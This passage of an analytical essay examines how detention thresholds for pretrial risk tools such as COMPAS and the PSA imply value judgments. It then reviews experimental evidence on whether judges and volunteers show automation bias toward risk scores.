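*Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) applies a threshold of this form to pretrial detention. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so neither needs a dollar value. If releasing an offender is twice as bad as jailing a harmless person, C1 is 1, C2 is 2 and the threshold is 1/3, or 33%. If jailing a harmless person is ten times as bad as releasing an offender, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%.

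Take 100 people who each have a 40% chance of offending:

| | Releasing an offender is twice as bad | Jailing a harmless person is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of detaining all 100 (60 are harmless) | 60 × 1 = 60 | 60 × 10 = 600 |
| Cost of releasing all 100 (40 offend) | 40 × 2 = 80 | 40 × 1 = 40 |
| **Cheaper choice** | **Detain** | **Release** |

Two judges could agree on every fact about these people and still make opposite decisions.

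The ten-to-one ratio comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about punishment. Mayson notes that Blackstone accepted far more mistakes against harmless people when the aim was to prevent crime, and didn't give a ratio for prevention.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the values that a threshold implies. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) points out that a threshold of 75% treats a false positive as three times as bad as a false negative. By the same arithmetic, a court that detains people at 8% risk is treating a mistaken release as at least 11.5 times as bad as a mistaken detention. A threshold of 50% also reflects a value judgment, that the two mistakes are equally bad.

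The formula leaves out the harm of jail to people who would have offended, which *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) counts. The threshold is then the harm of detention divided by the harm of the crime it prevents. If the crime is twice as bad as the detention, the threshold is 50% instead of 33%. If the detention is at least as bad as the crime, it isn't worthwhile even if the person will certainly offend. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) similarly measures the harm of detention in units of crime prevented. Its calculation covers only immediate effects, so if a detainee loses his job and commits a crime a year later, it would leave out that crime.

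### Objections to trading liberty for safety

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, derives a similar threshold but warns that weighing expected harms is only one approach to ethics. Jailing someone needlessly arguably violates that person's rights as well as harming them. People who take rights seriously often deny that a violation is just a large harm that enough benefit to others could outweigh. Ronald Dworkin, for example, objects to detaining anyone because of a prediction, and on that view no score would justify detention.

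In *Taming Dangerousness*, Baughman (2024) argues that by concentrating on how dangerous defendants are, reformers have inadvertently made detention the default and neglected the constitutional rights that require release. In her view, pretrial liberty and public safety don't conflict.

Long answers the first objection by arguing that a court that detains some people and releases others is using a threshold, whether or not it says so, and that the threshold reflects how bad the court considers each kind of mistake. That seems right, but the court could still reject the formula. It could treat rights as a limit, for instance by refusing to detain anyone to prevent a property crime, and weigh the harm from each kind of mistake only in the remaining cases.

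US law allows some weighing of public safety against a defendant's liberty. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the federal statute that lets judges detain defendants they consider dangerous before trial, reasoning that the government's interest in safety can outweigh a person's interest in liberty. It also said such detention must be a "carefully limited exception". Stevenson and Mayson (2022), in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, read the case as setting a cost-benefit test, which requires detention to prevent more harm than it causes. They don't endorse the test, but they try to work out what it would require if courts took it seriously.

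One way to check a proposed threshold is to apply it to people who aren't accused of a crime. Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits the motor vehicle office and jails those with at least a 16% chance of arrest in the next six months. That was the arrest rate among defendants whom a Florida pretrial tool classed as high risk. Most people would presumably object to jailing the drivers. Mayson argues that the law has no clear reason to treat a defendant differently from an equally dangerous driver, because it presumes the defendant innocent. If she is right, the same threshold has to apply to both.

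### How many days in jail are as bad as a burglary

Stevenson and Mayson wrote that, to their knowledge, no statute or court had set a risk standard that tied a numerical probability to a defined period. A standard needs both, because a 10% chance of violence within a week is far more alarming than a 10% chance within two years. Professional standards also use words instead of numbers. The 2024 standards of NAPSA, the US association of pretrial services agencies, would reserve detention for people who present an "unmanageable risk" of a dangerous or violent crime or of willfully missing court.

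To find a number, Stevenson and Mayson surveyed people, asking them to compare the harm of jail directly with the harm of crime. Researchers often ask how much people would pay to avoid such harms, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one. In a podcast interview, UVA Law's *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, Stevenson explains that participants first listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being a crime victim. They then chose between, say, a month in jail and being the victim of a burglary. If they preferred jail, the next choice involved a longer stay. Finally, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

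Participants imagined both experiences happening to themselves. Stevenson thought that if they had been asked about a stranger facing jail, many would have assumed he had done something bad and cared less about his suffering.

The median participant considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as a serious assault. The medians were almost the same among people who had been in jail or had a loved one who had, and among people who had experienced crime personally or through a loved one.

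*Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article by Stevenson and Mayson for a general audience in The Appeal, gives an example of a risk that might justify detention: a 50% chance that a person will commit a serious assault within two weeks, if the court would hold them for only those two weeks. Detaining two such people would take a total of one month in jail and prevent one assault on average, and the example treats those harms as equal. Jailing one person for a whole month would require near certainty of an assault in that month. A shorter stay lowers the threshold, but it also leaves less time for the assault to happen.

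No tool comes close to identifying such people. In COMPAS data that Stevenson and Mayson cite, even the highest-risk group had only a 2.5% chance of arrest for a violent offense within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one violent offense. By the median answer, this would cause 40 times as much harm as it prevents.

That conclusion depends heavily on using the median. Carter (2021), in *Visualizing Relative Harm and Detention*, reproduces the spread of answers, and dividing a month by each answer gives the threshold that the participant's view implies:

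| Participant's place in the ranking | Jail time as bad as a serious assault | Chance of an assault that would justify a month in jail |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5 days | None is high enough |
| Median | 1 month | 100% |
| 75th percentile | 6 months | 17% |
| 90th percentile | 3.5 years | 2.4% |

A participant at the 90th percentile could therefore barely justify jailing the COMPAS group with a 2.5% risk, if every violent offense were as bad as a serious assault. Most participants could not, but their thresholds varied widely, and the survey gives no obvious reason for the law to follow the median one.

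The survey also left out murder, rape and domestic violence. Stevenson and Mayson didn't expect the method to work well for these crimes, since almost anyone would accept a lifetime in jail to avoid being murdered. They are among the crimes judges most want to prevent, so a small chance of one could justify detention even by the median participant's standards. In Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, Stevenson, Mayson and two colleagues acknowledge that people may imagine jail or crime inaccurately, and that the answers cover only direct harm to the detainee or victim, not the harm that jail and crime do to families and neighborhoods.

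Stevenson and Mayson argue that a defendant's suffering should count as much as a victim's, because the law forbids punishment before conviction. But they admit that equal weight can seem unjust when there is credible evidence that the defendant threatened a particular person. Giving the defendant's suffering less weight would lower the threshold.

### One set of scores, two cutoffs

Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2025) examined what different thresholds would do to the same defendants. They used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had obtained under freedom of information law. In their test sample of 1,440 people, 514 committed a new crime within two years. The researchers counted the mistakes a judge would make by jailing everyone at or above a certain score. Subtracting the people the judge would miss from the 514 gives the last column:

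| Who goes to jail | Jailed, no new crime (false positives) | Released, new crime (false negatives) | Jailed, new crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 4 and up | 577 | 73 | 441 |
| Scores of 7 and up | 239 | 275 | 239 |
| Nobody | 0 | 514 | 0 |

A judge who jailed everyone scoring 7 or higher would make 514 mistakes, as many as a judge who released everyone. The cutoff with the fewest mistakes was 9.

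Lowering the cutoff from 7 to 4 would have jailed another 540 people, of whom 202 (37%) committed a new crime and 338 didn't. Under the formula, a judge who thinks a mistaken release is twice as bad as a mistaken detention should jail them, since 37% is above the 33% threshold. A judge who uses the ten-to-one ratio should release them.

These numbers don't show what would happen before trial, because the data record new crimes over two years. Most defendants wait much less time for trial, so far fewer would offend before their cases ended. The study also labels risk levels inconsistently. It gives COMPAS's usual boundaries, with medium risk starting at 5 and high risk at 8, but then describes a cutoff of 4 as medium risk and a cutoff of 7 as high risk. The counts for 4 and 7 therefore don't show what would happen if judges followed COMPAS's usual boundaries.

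Engel and colleagues call the large number of false positives "anti-defendant bias", and say that COMPAS is biased against all defendants. But any tool, even a perfectly calibrated one, will produce many false positives if the threshold is low, because most people with a 20% risk don't offend. The researchers anticipate this objection, and show in simulations that a low threshold leads to much more unnecessary detention when most defendants are low risk than when risk is spread evenly. However, that difference depends on the risk levels of the people police arrest, and it would affect any tool.

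"Bias" is therefore a misleading word for what they found, because it suggests that the scores are too high, which these counts can't show. COMPAS's manual also leaves it to the user to decide what level of risk is a problem, and it suggests supervision for high scores. Engel and colleagues have a better argument about disclosure. They argue that a judge who sees "medium risk" isn't told how many harmless people a cutoff at that point would put in jail, and they want legislatures to choose the cutoff openly.

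They also built a model that makes as few mistakes as possible. It would release 761 of the 926 people who committed no new crime, but also 313 of the 514 who did. They don't claim this is the right balance, since counting all mistakes equally is a value judgment too.

### What a violence flag can achieve

Most of the crimes in the Broward data weren't violent. Violent crime before trial is much rarer, which makes it hard to flag accurately. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how hard it is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a tool is to flag someone who will commit a violent crime than someone who won't. The odds that a flagged person will commit a violent crime equal the odds for everyone assessed multiplied by this ratio.

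Suppose 3% of defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, or odds of 3 to 97. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies those odds by 4, to 12 to 97, so 11% of flagged people would be arrested for a violent crime. Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. A tool would need a ratio of about 16 to reach the 33% threshold and about 323 to reach 91%. Recalibrating the scores would not raise a tool's ratio.

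The strongest objection, as Pollanen acknowledges, is that the rate among released defendants may understate the true rate of violence. But doubling that rate to 6% would raise the 11% figure only to about 20%.

Pollanen also compares these percentages with standards of proof, citing a 1982 survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" at about 75% on average. Pollanen offers the comparison only as an analogy, and it is a loose one because a standard of proof doesn't set a level of risk.

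Results from Albuquerque, New Mexico, are close to what Pollanen's calculation predicts. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness*, studied 15,134 felony defendants with Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores whom courts there released between 2017 and 2021. Of the 453 who had both the highest score for new crime and the violence flag, 30 (7%) faced a new violent felony charge before their case ended, compared with 3% of all released defendants. If courts had jailed all 453, they would have jailed about 15 people for each violent felony charge they prevented.

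Moore and colleagues report that 71% of the group were false positives, by which they mean people with no new charge of any kind. Both the meaning of "false" and the group in the denominator affect that figure, as other calculations from their data show:

| What the percentage describes | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people with no new charge | 323 of 453 | 71% |
| Flagged people with no new violent charge | 402 of 453 | 89% |
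| Flagged people with no new violent felony charge | 423 of 453 | 93% |
| People with no new charge who had been flagged | 323 of 12,388 | 2.6% |

The last row is the false positive rate in the usual sense. A supporter of the tool could truthfully cite 2.6%, and an opponent could truthfully cite 93%. The 93% figure is the relevant one for a judge who wants to prevent violent felonies. In the 71% figure, a new shoplifting charge counts as evidence that detention was justified.

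Charges are an imperfect measure of crime. Moore and colleagues cite survey estimates that victims report about half of aggravated assaults and a third of rapes and sexual assaults to the police, so some of the 423 may have committed violent felonies that led to no charge. On the other hand, a Los Angeles study found that fewer than a third of pretrial rearrests led to convictions, though some cases were still open.

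### The threshold in a county's grid

A national tool scored defendants in Albuquerque, but local stakeholders drew up the grid that turned those scores into recommendations. In Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, the top category is called "Detain if Constitutional Conditions are Met". A defendant falls into it by scoring 6 on the risk of either a new crime or a missed court date, or 5 on both. The grid then recommends a hearing on whether the state constitution allows detention, and release under the strictest conditions if it doesn't.

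The 21-year-old accused of stealing a car, who scores 4 for missed court and 5 for new arrest, would fall just outside the top category. One more point for missed court would put him in it, even without a violence flag. A 6 for missed court is enough even for someone with a low new-arrest score. Yet the constitutional test applied at the hearing is about danger to other people, not missing court. Whoever drew the county's boundary there was deciding which risks should lead a court to consider jail and how high they had to be, and no fact about defendants required that choice.

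Of the 2,387 released people in that category, 5% faced a new violent felony charge and 71% faced no new charge. A county that wanted to target violence could also have required the flag, which would have cut the group to 710 and raised the share charged with a new violent felony to 7%. A county more worried about missed crimes could have included people with lower scores.

The PSA's developers now say that courts shouldn't use it to decide between release and detention, though they first presented it as suitable for that. Moore and colleagues found that many jurisdictions still interpret the highest scores as a recommendation to detain. They compare this to a rebuttable presumption, a law that treats certain defendants as dangerous unless the defense shows otherwise. Both follow the rule "if these facts are present, detain", though a judge can still reject a grid's recommendation.

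Some states have given a grid or a label direct legal force. When Mayson wrote in 2018, New Jersey allowed judges to detain someone based on the recommendation alone, which made the tool's cutoff the legal threshold in practice. A law California passed in 2018 would have presumed defendants dangerous if a tool had "assessed" them as "high risk", so whoever defined that label would have decided much of what the law meant. Voters repealed it in 2020, before it took effect.

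Engel and colleagues argue that elected legislatures should set the threshold, because they answer to the public for the harm from both detention and release. But legislatures can choose badly. Moore and colleagues tested a rule of detaining everyone charged with a violent felony, which would have detained 5,986 defendants who had been released. Only 4% of them were charged with a new violent felony, and 86% faced no new charge. The rule was less accurate than the PSA's top score combined with its violence flag. The rules in two bills introduced in New Mexico in 2022 were little better than choosing among the released defendants at random.

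Public pressure also tends to push thresholds down. When a released defendant commits a terrible crime, the press names the defendant and the victim, but no one can tell which jailed defendants would have harmed nobody if released. After Moore's team published its findings, a spokesperson for New Mexico's governor ignored the percentages and pointed to the nearly 100 released defendants charged with violent felonies, saying "that's nearly 100 victims and families".

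## What automation bias is and how experiments test for it

Judges can usually reject a risk assessment instrument's recommendation, so the threshold in a county's grid affects defendants only to the extent that judges act on it. A common worry is that they will do so too readily. *Automation bias* means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves. It can lead a person to follow the output even though other information shows that it is wrong (a commission error), or to miss something because the system didn't flag it (an omission error).

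Suppose the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car has a pending charge on his record that belongs to another man with the same name. Three of his seven points for new arrest come from that charge. The judge makes a commission error if the defendant's lawyer points out the mistake and the judge still orders close monitoring because the report gives the defendant a 5. An omission error could happen with a 45-year-old who has no record and the lowest possible scores. The police report mentions that he threatened a former partner, which the PSA doesn't count, but the judge only skims the police report because the scores are low and never learns of the threat.

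The concept of automation bias comes from research in the 1990s on pilots and others who worked with automated aids. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, connect that research to the courts and cite a warning that automation can act as a "moral buffer", which leaves people feeling less responsible for their decisions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, add that people are especially likely to default to a system's suggestion when they are short of time and know that the system usually outperforms them. Judges are short of time in bail hearings that last only a few minutes.

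It is harder to say when a risk score is wrong, because a new arrest doesn't prove a 30% estimate wrong. A score is wrong if it is based on a false record or if the tool is badly calibrated for people like the defendant. Even a score that is right about the group can mislead a judge who knows something important that the tool left out.

### Behavior that resembles automation bias

A judge who does what the tool recommends may have other reasons, and some of them are good ones. A judge can also give a score too little weight. The examples in this table are hypothetical:

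| What is going on | Courtroom example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The judge reads "43%" and settles on 40%, but would have drifted toward any number, including one from the prosecutor | The same number has the same pull when it comes from another source |
| Justified reliance | The judge knows that the county has tested the tool, has no other information about the defendant, and uses the score | Decisions improve, and the judge drops the score when someone shows that it is wrong |
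| Mere agreement | The judge decides on release after reading the file, then sees that the tool recommends release too | The judge makes the same decision without the tool |
| Fear of blame | The judge thinks a man is safe to release but detains him, because newspapers would report that the court ignored a "high" score | The judge's private estimate differs from the decision, and the decision changes if nobody will see the score |
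| Distrust of algorithms | The judge ignores a low score from a tool but would have accepted the same estimate from a probation officer | The same advice counts for less when people think a machine produced it |

Several of these influences can affect one decision. A judge might start from the score, have sound reasons to trust it and also be thinking about how the press will cover the ruling. Researchers who see only the ruling can't tell these influences apart.

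Fear of blame is especially easy to mistake for automation bias, because in both cases the judge gives a score more weight than it deserves. But a judge who fears blame may know that the score is wrong. Better information about the tool would help a judge who trusts it too much, but not one who is worried about reelection.

### Why an agreement rate proves little

Suppose a court reports that its judges matched the tool's recommendation in 70% of cases. The judges would often have reached the same result without the tool, because its recommendations were based on the same criminal records they read. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that they relied heavily on it.

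Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, build this into a model of a judge. The judge has a default decision for each case, which is what would happen without the tool. If the recommendation matches the default, nothing changes. If it doesn't, the judge follows the recommendation with some probability, which Raji and Liu call the judge's responsiveness. When *a* is the share of cases in which the default already matches and *r* is the average responsiveness in the rest, the agreement rate is:

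*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

Very different judges can therefore produce the same 70%:

| Cases in 100 that would have matched anyway | Cases the judge changed to match | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0 | 0% |
| 60 | 10 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 25 | 45 | 60% |

The tool made no difference to the decisions of the judge in the top row, while the judge in the bottom row switched to the tool's answer in most cases where they had disagreed with it. The agreement rate can't distinguish the two judges, and it is always at least as high as the responsiveness.

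A judge's decision can often match a tool's recommendation even when the judge hasn't seen it. In the Dane County trial, court staff gave the judge PSA results in some cases and withheld them in others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compares the judge's decisions in the cases without PSA results with what the tool would have recommended. In 54.1% of those cases, the judge chose a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a cash payment, and the tool would have recommended the same. This figure excludes any cases in which the judge's decision and the tool's recommendation were both cash bail.

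A low agreement rate does not rule out automation bias either, because a judge who rejects half of all recommendations could still be following the tool in the cases where it is wrong.

### How to measure the pull of a score

To find out whether a tool changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. They can ask for an answer, show the score and ask again. This shows who changed their mind and in which cases, but people who are asked twice may think they are expected to change their answer, and some will defend the one they have already given. Alternatively, researchers can show the score to one randomly chosen group and compare its answers with those of a group that never sees it. This is closer to how courts work, but it shows only average effects.

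Researchers also need to measure how far people move. The usual measure for percentages is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a judge first puts a man's risk at 20%, sees a tool's estimate of 60% and settles on 30%, the judge has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the tool's estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and 1 means the judge adopted it completely. Researchers often leave out cases where the first estimate is already close to the advice, because dividing by such a small difference makes the measure erratic.

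A weight near 1 may be ideal if the tool predicts much better than the person, so a high weight alone isn't evidence of bias. Researchers therefore have to include cases where the tool is wrong and compare how people treat good and bad advice. Someone who relies on a tool sensibly will move toward its advice more often when the advice is right, while someone with a strong automation bias will move toward it about as often either way, even when available information should have warned them.

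### Lay volunteers and predictions of rearrest

In most experiments of this kind, researchers recruit and pay members of the public online. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), 103 Americans read short descriptions of 50 real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The researchers recruited people whose profiles on the recruitment site said they had served on a jury. For each defendant, participants predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. They then saw a computer program's yes-or-no prediction and a note that the program was right 68% of the time, and answered again.

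Participants changed only 390 of their 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. This is a very small effect by one measure and a moderate one by another, because people seldom had a reason to change:

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program before seeing its prediction | 3,692 of 5,150 | 71.7% |
| Agreed with it afterward | 3,982 of 5,150 | 77.3% |
| Changed their prediction in either direction | 390 of 5,150 | 7.6% |
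| Switched to the program's side after disagreeing | 340 of 1,458 | 23% |

Participants kept their own view in about three-quarters of their disagreements with the program, so the 77.3% of changes that went toward its prediction would, taken alone, overstate how often people deferred to it. The other 50 changes went against the program and were made by people who had at first agreed with it. Accuracy rose slightly, from 60.2% to 61.6%, but participants would have reached 68% by copying the program every time.

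Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted no new crime. That is true as a share of all predictions, but participants had disagreed with such advice far more often to begin with. As a share of initial disagreements, advice that would count against a defendant had more effect. The number of people who disagreed fell by 26% (from 309 to 229) when the program predicted a new crime, and by 18% (from 1,149 to 939) when it predicted none.

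In follow-up experiments, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told some participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended, but this didn't make them more likely to follow the program. Paying people for correct predictions made no difference either. Only payments for following the advice had an effect. In one version, participants earned 10 pence whenever they agreed with the program, even if it was wrong. If they disagreed with it, they gained 20 pence for being right and lost 50 pence for being wrong. The share of changed predictions roughly doubled, to about 16%.

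That payment scheme resembles the situation of a judge who expects criticism only for overruling a tool and being wrong. Participants could respond to the payments without trusting the program more, so a rise in real judges' agreement with a tool might also reflect the penalties they face. The payments also raised accuracy, to 64.5%, because the program was better at the task than most participants. With only 20 people in each group, these follow-ups could have missed modest effects.

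Green and Chen used a control group instead of asking people twice. They recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and gave each of them 25 profiles of defendants whom courts had released before trial. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant had missed court or been arrested again. Only some participants saw the estimate from a risk tool, which had an AUC of 0.67 and which the researchers had built to resemble tools in use.

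| | People without the tool | People with the tool | The tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate, with a threshold of 50% | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The accuracy score is 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, so answering "50%" for everyone earns 0.75. Participants without the tool scored barely above that. The tool helped, but participants who saw it still did worse than if they had copied its answers. About 30% of the defendants in the full dataset had missed court or been rearrested. If the rate was the same among the 500 in the experiment, answering "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant with the tool scored.

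Participants gave the tool considerable weight, averaging 0.61 on a group version of the weight-of-advice measure. Their ratings of its accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy on the defendants they saw, and those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Of 156 participants who described their strategy, the 10 who said they had followed the tool completely scored highest and the 9 who said they had ignored it scored lowest. These results are more consistent with people misjudging when to rely on the tool than with people following it blindly.

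The defendant's race also affected how people used the tool. Its influence was almost the same for Black and White defendants when its estimate was lower than the control group's, but 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants when its estimate was higher. The tool raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, a small difference that wasn't statistically significant when the researchers compared averages for each defendant. Participants also tended to go above the tool's estimate for people with many past convictions, although the tool had already counted those convictions.

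Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, looked for the same racial pattern and didn't find it. Their 531 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether people sentenced by Pennsylvania courts were rearrested within three years. After 14 practice cases with feedback, participants assessed 25 more with help from a tool. About half saw the tool's estimate together with the person's profile. The others made their own prediction first, then saw the estimate and could revise.

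This design tests for anchoring. If people anchor on a score, those who see it at the start should finish closer to it than those who have already formed a view. Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite, with people who answered first finishing closer to the tool's prediction. Perhaps being asked a second time prompted them to compromise. In an earlier experiment, also on Mechanical Turk, Green and Chen (2019, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*) found that people predicted better if they recorded an answer before seeing the tool's. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the two groups' accuracy was nearly identical. The evidence on anchoring to risk scores is therefore mixed, although Fogliato and colleagues cite several studies in which other numbers did anchor judicial decisions.

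How much reliance they found also depended on whether participants answered with a percentage or with yes or no. Participants gave both answers for each person. After seeing the tool's estimate, they moved their percentages substantially toward it but rarely changed their yes-or-no predictions. They often predicted that someone would be rearrested after putting the chance well under 50%. Overall, they predicted that 59% of the people would be rearrested, while the tool predicted 30% and the true figure was 42%.

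All of these participants were members of the public. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) compared online volunteers with more specialized participants, including professionals. The study used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the risk tool of the Catalan justice department in Spain. Participants predicted whether people leaving prison would return to prison for a new crime within two years. Every group's predictions improved when participants could revise them with the tool's help, and the professionals generally did better than the others. This average improvement suggests that much of the reliance on the tool was justified, though some participants may still have followed bad advice.

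To find out how often that happens, someone has to separate the cases in which the advice was right from those in which it was wrong. Berger and colleagues did so for ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. One was from the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, and the rest covered tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with correct advice, they adopted it only 34% of the time. When they disagreed with incorrect advice, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. For every 1,000 decisions, that works out roughly as follows:

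| The AI disagreed with the person and was | Decisions | Person followed the AI | Person kept their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 210 | 71 | 139 |
| Wrong | 130 | 26 | 104 |

The 26 are commission errors in a broad sense, since the person had the right answer and gave it up. The 139 are the opposite mistake and were about five times as common. People showed some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they followed it more often when it was right, but their main failing was sticking to their first answer. The same tendencies appeared in all ten datasets, though only one concerned crime.

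The American experiments on rearrest provide almost no evidence about omission errors. Their participants saw brief profiles drawn from the same court records that the tools used. The profiles contained nothing important that the tool could miss and a careless reader could then overlook, such as a threat in a police report or a mistaken pending charge.

### Judges, lawyers and mock jurors

In *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants*, Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2019) asked 340 American judges to sentence a fictional defendant who was either relatively affluent or relatively poor. Some judges received a risk assessment and others didn't. Judges who received it were less likely to incarcerate the affluent defendant. They sentenced the poorer defendant more severely, according to Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and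 algorithms in criminal justice*.

This is strong evidence that risk information can change what judges say they would do, but it isn't evidence of automation bias. Judges who simply deferred to a tool should have moved in the same direction whoever the defendant was. These judges seem to have read the information differently depending on the defendant's class, perhaps as reassurance about one defendant and confirmation of a suspicion about the other. Zottola and colleagues found a similar interaction with race among pretrial professionals. The experiment with judges also had no right answer to compare their sentences with, so it can't show which of them gave the assessment too much weight.

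*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) tested whether professionals trust algorithms more than people. In autumn 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, of whom only about 29 (2.8%) were judges. Participants read eight profiles from Broward County and estimated each person's chance of another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The researchers randomly attributed the second estimate to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the participant, but the number was the same whichever source they named.

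Participants gave the algorithm's estimate about 6% more weight than the judge's, and the judge's about 12% more than the survey's. But most relied mainly on their own judgment, with 79% giving the advice less than half the weight, compared with 72% of members of the public in an earlier study with a similar design.

Participants' stated opinions of algorithms poorly predicted how they used them. One participant called algorithms unreliable for predicting human behavior but changed every initial estimate to match the algorithm's. Another wrote that "Algorithms are good" but gave the advice no weight. Surveys that ask judges whether they trust risk tools may therefore overstate or understate how much judges rely on them.

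The experiment is good evidence against a general distrust of algorithms among legal professionals, but weaker evidence about automation bias, because Kennedy and colleagues didn't compare responses to right and wrong estimates. They also described the algorithm as drawing on thousands of past defendants' records, which is a sensible reason to give it more weight than one judge's opinion. In their other experiments, participants deciding on warrants based on facial recognition gave algorithms more weight than eyewitnesses and informants. But when deciding sentence length, participants relied most on prosecutors and experienced probation officers, and gave an algorithm about the same weight as a judge.

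In Japan, lay judges sit with professional judges and help choose the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) reports two experiments there in which online participants acted as jurors and received conflicting sentencing advice from a judge and an AI. One recommended prison and the other a suspended sentence, and the researchers varied which adviser made which recommendation. In the first experiment, run in late 2023, participants read about a woman who had killed her husband. Some read that he had regularly beaten her, and others that she was fed up with his chronic illness. The second experiment used the case of a man who had killed his mother. After excluding everyone who failed an attention check, the researchers analyzed answers from 787 people in the first experiment and 860 in the second.

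Participants answered on a scale from 1 for a suspended sentence to 8 for prison. The average was 3.43 for the abused wife and 5.20 for the other defendant, so the circumstances mattered a great deal. Whether the AI or the judge favored prison made no detectable difference in either experiment. Watamura and colleagues take this as a sign that jurors may consider an AI's opinion on a par with a judge's. But the results would have been the same if participants had ignored both advisers, and the experiments can't rule that out because no group decided without advice. The AI also recommended a sentence rather than estimating a risk, so deferring to it would have meant letting it make the whole decision.

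### How far the results apply to judges

Volunteers are useful for studying how people combine a number with their own impressions, because researchers can recruit hundreds of them, control exactly what they see and compare their predictions with what the defendants really did. Hypothetical cases seem workable with real judges too, since random assignment balances differences in experience and local customs if the sample is large enough. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues are more pessimistic and argue that these differences are too great for such cases to work well. The practical difficulty is persuading enough judges to take part, though Skeem and colleagues found 340.

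A bigger obstacle is that volunteers predict whether someone will be arrested, while judges decide what to do about that risk. Fogliato and colleagues analyzed real sentencing decisions and found that they depended on the seriousness of the crime as well as the chance of rearrest. If an experiment treated rulings as predictions, a judge who jailed a low-scoring person for a serious crime would wrongly seem to distrust the tool.

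Judges also have more information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that a judge can consider things no tool records, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, but can also be swayed by irrelevant ones, such as a defendant's manner. The extra information gives a judge a chance to catch a tool's mistakes, but also more excuses to reject good advice. An experiment that leaves it out can't show which effect is larger.

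Even findings about how well volunteers predict depend on the set-up. A well-known experiment found that laypeople predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, got nearly the same result when they repeated it under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted more accurately than people in three other datasets. This matters for automation bias because how much someone should rely on a tool depends on how much better it predicts than they do. If judges predict better than volunteers, a weight of advice that would be sensible for a volunteer could be too high for a judge.

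The median participant in the Pennsylvania experiment spent 10 seconds on each case, and about 900 of the 1,438 people who started it failed an attention check. A hurried judge may not spend much longer on a score, but will see the defendant, hear from lawyers and perhaps have to explain the decision. It isn't clear whether judges are more or less prone to automation bias than volunteers, because their caseloads encourage shortcuts but their experience makes them more confident in their own view.

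Experiments with working judges avoid many of these problems but can still mislead. In the Dane County trial, one judge saw the PSA only in even-numbered cases. An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Raji and Liu suggest that a judge in that position might ignore the scores to treat all defendants consistently, and might respond more if every case came with one. They also model a judge who becomes less responsive after too many high-risk warnings, or after seeing the tool make mistakes. They explore these assumed behaviors with simulations and did not observe them in the Dane County judge.

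## What happened to decisions when courts adopted scores

The first randomized trial of a risk assessment instrument in real court hearings took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random half of first appearances between mid-2017 and the end of 2019, the court commissioner and the lawyers on both sides received the defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores and a recommendation. The commissioner, a judicial officer, chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no payment.

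### More cash bail, the same amount of crime

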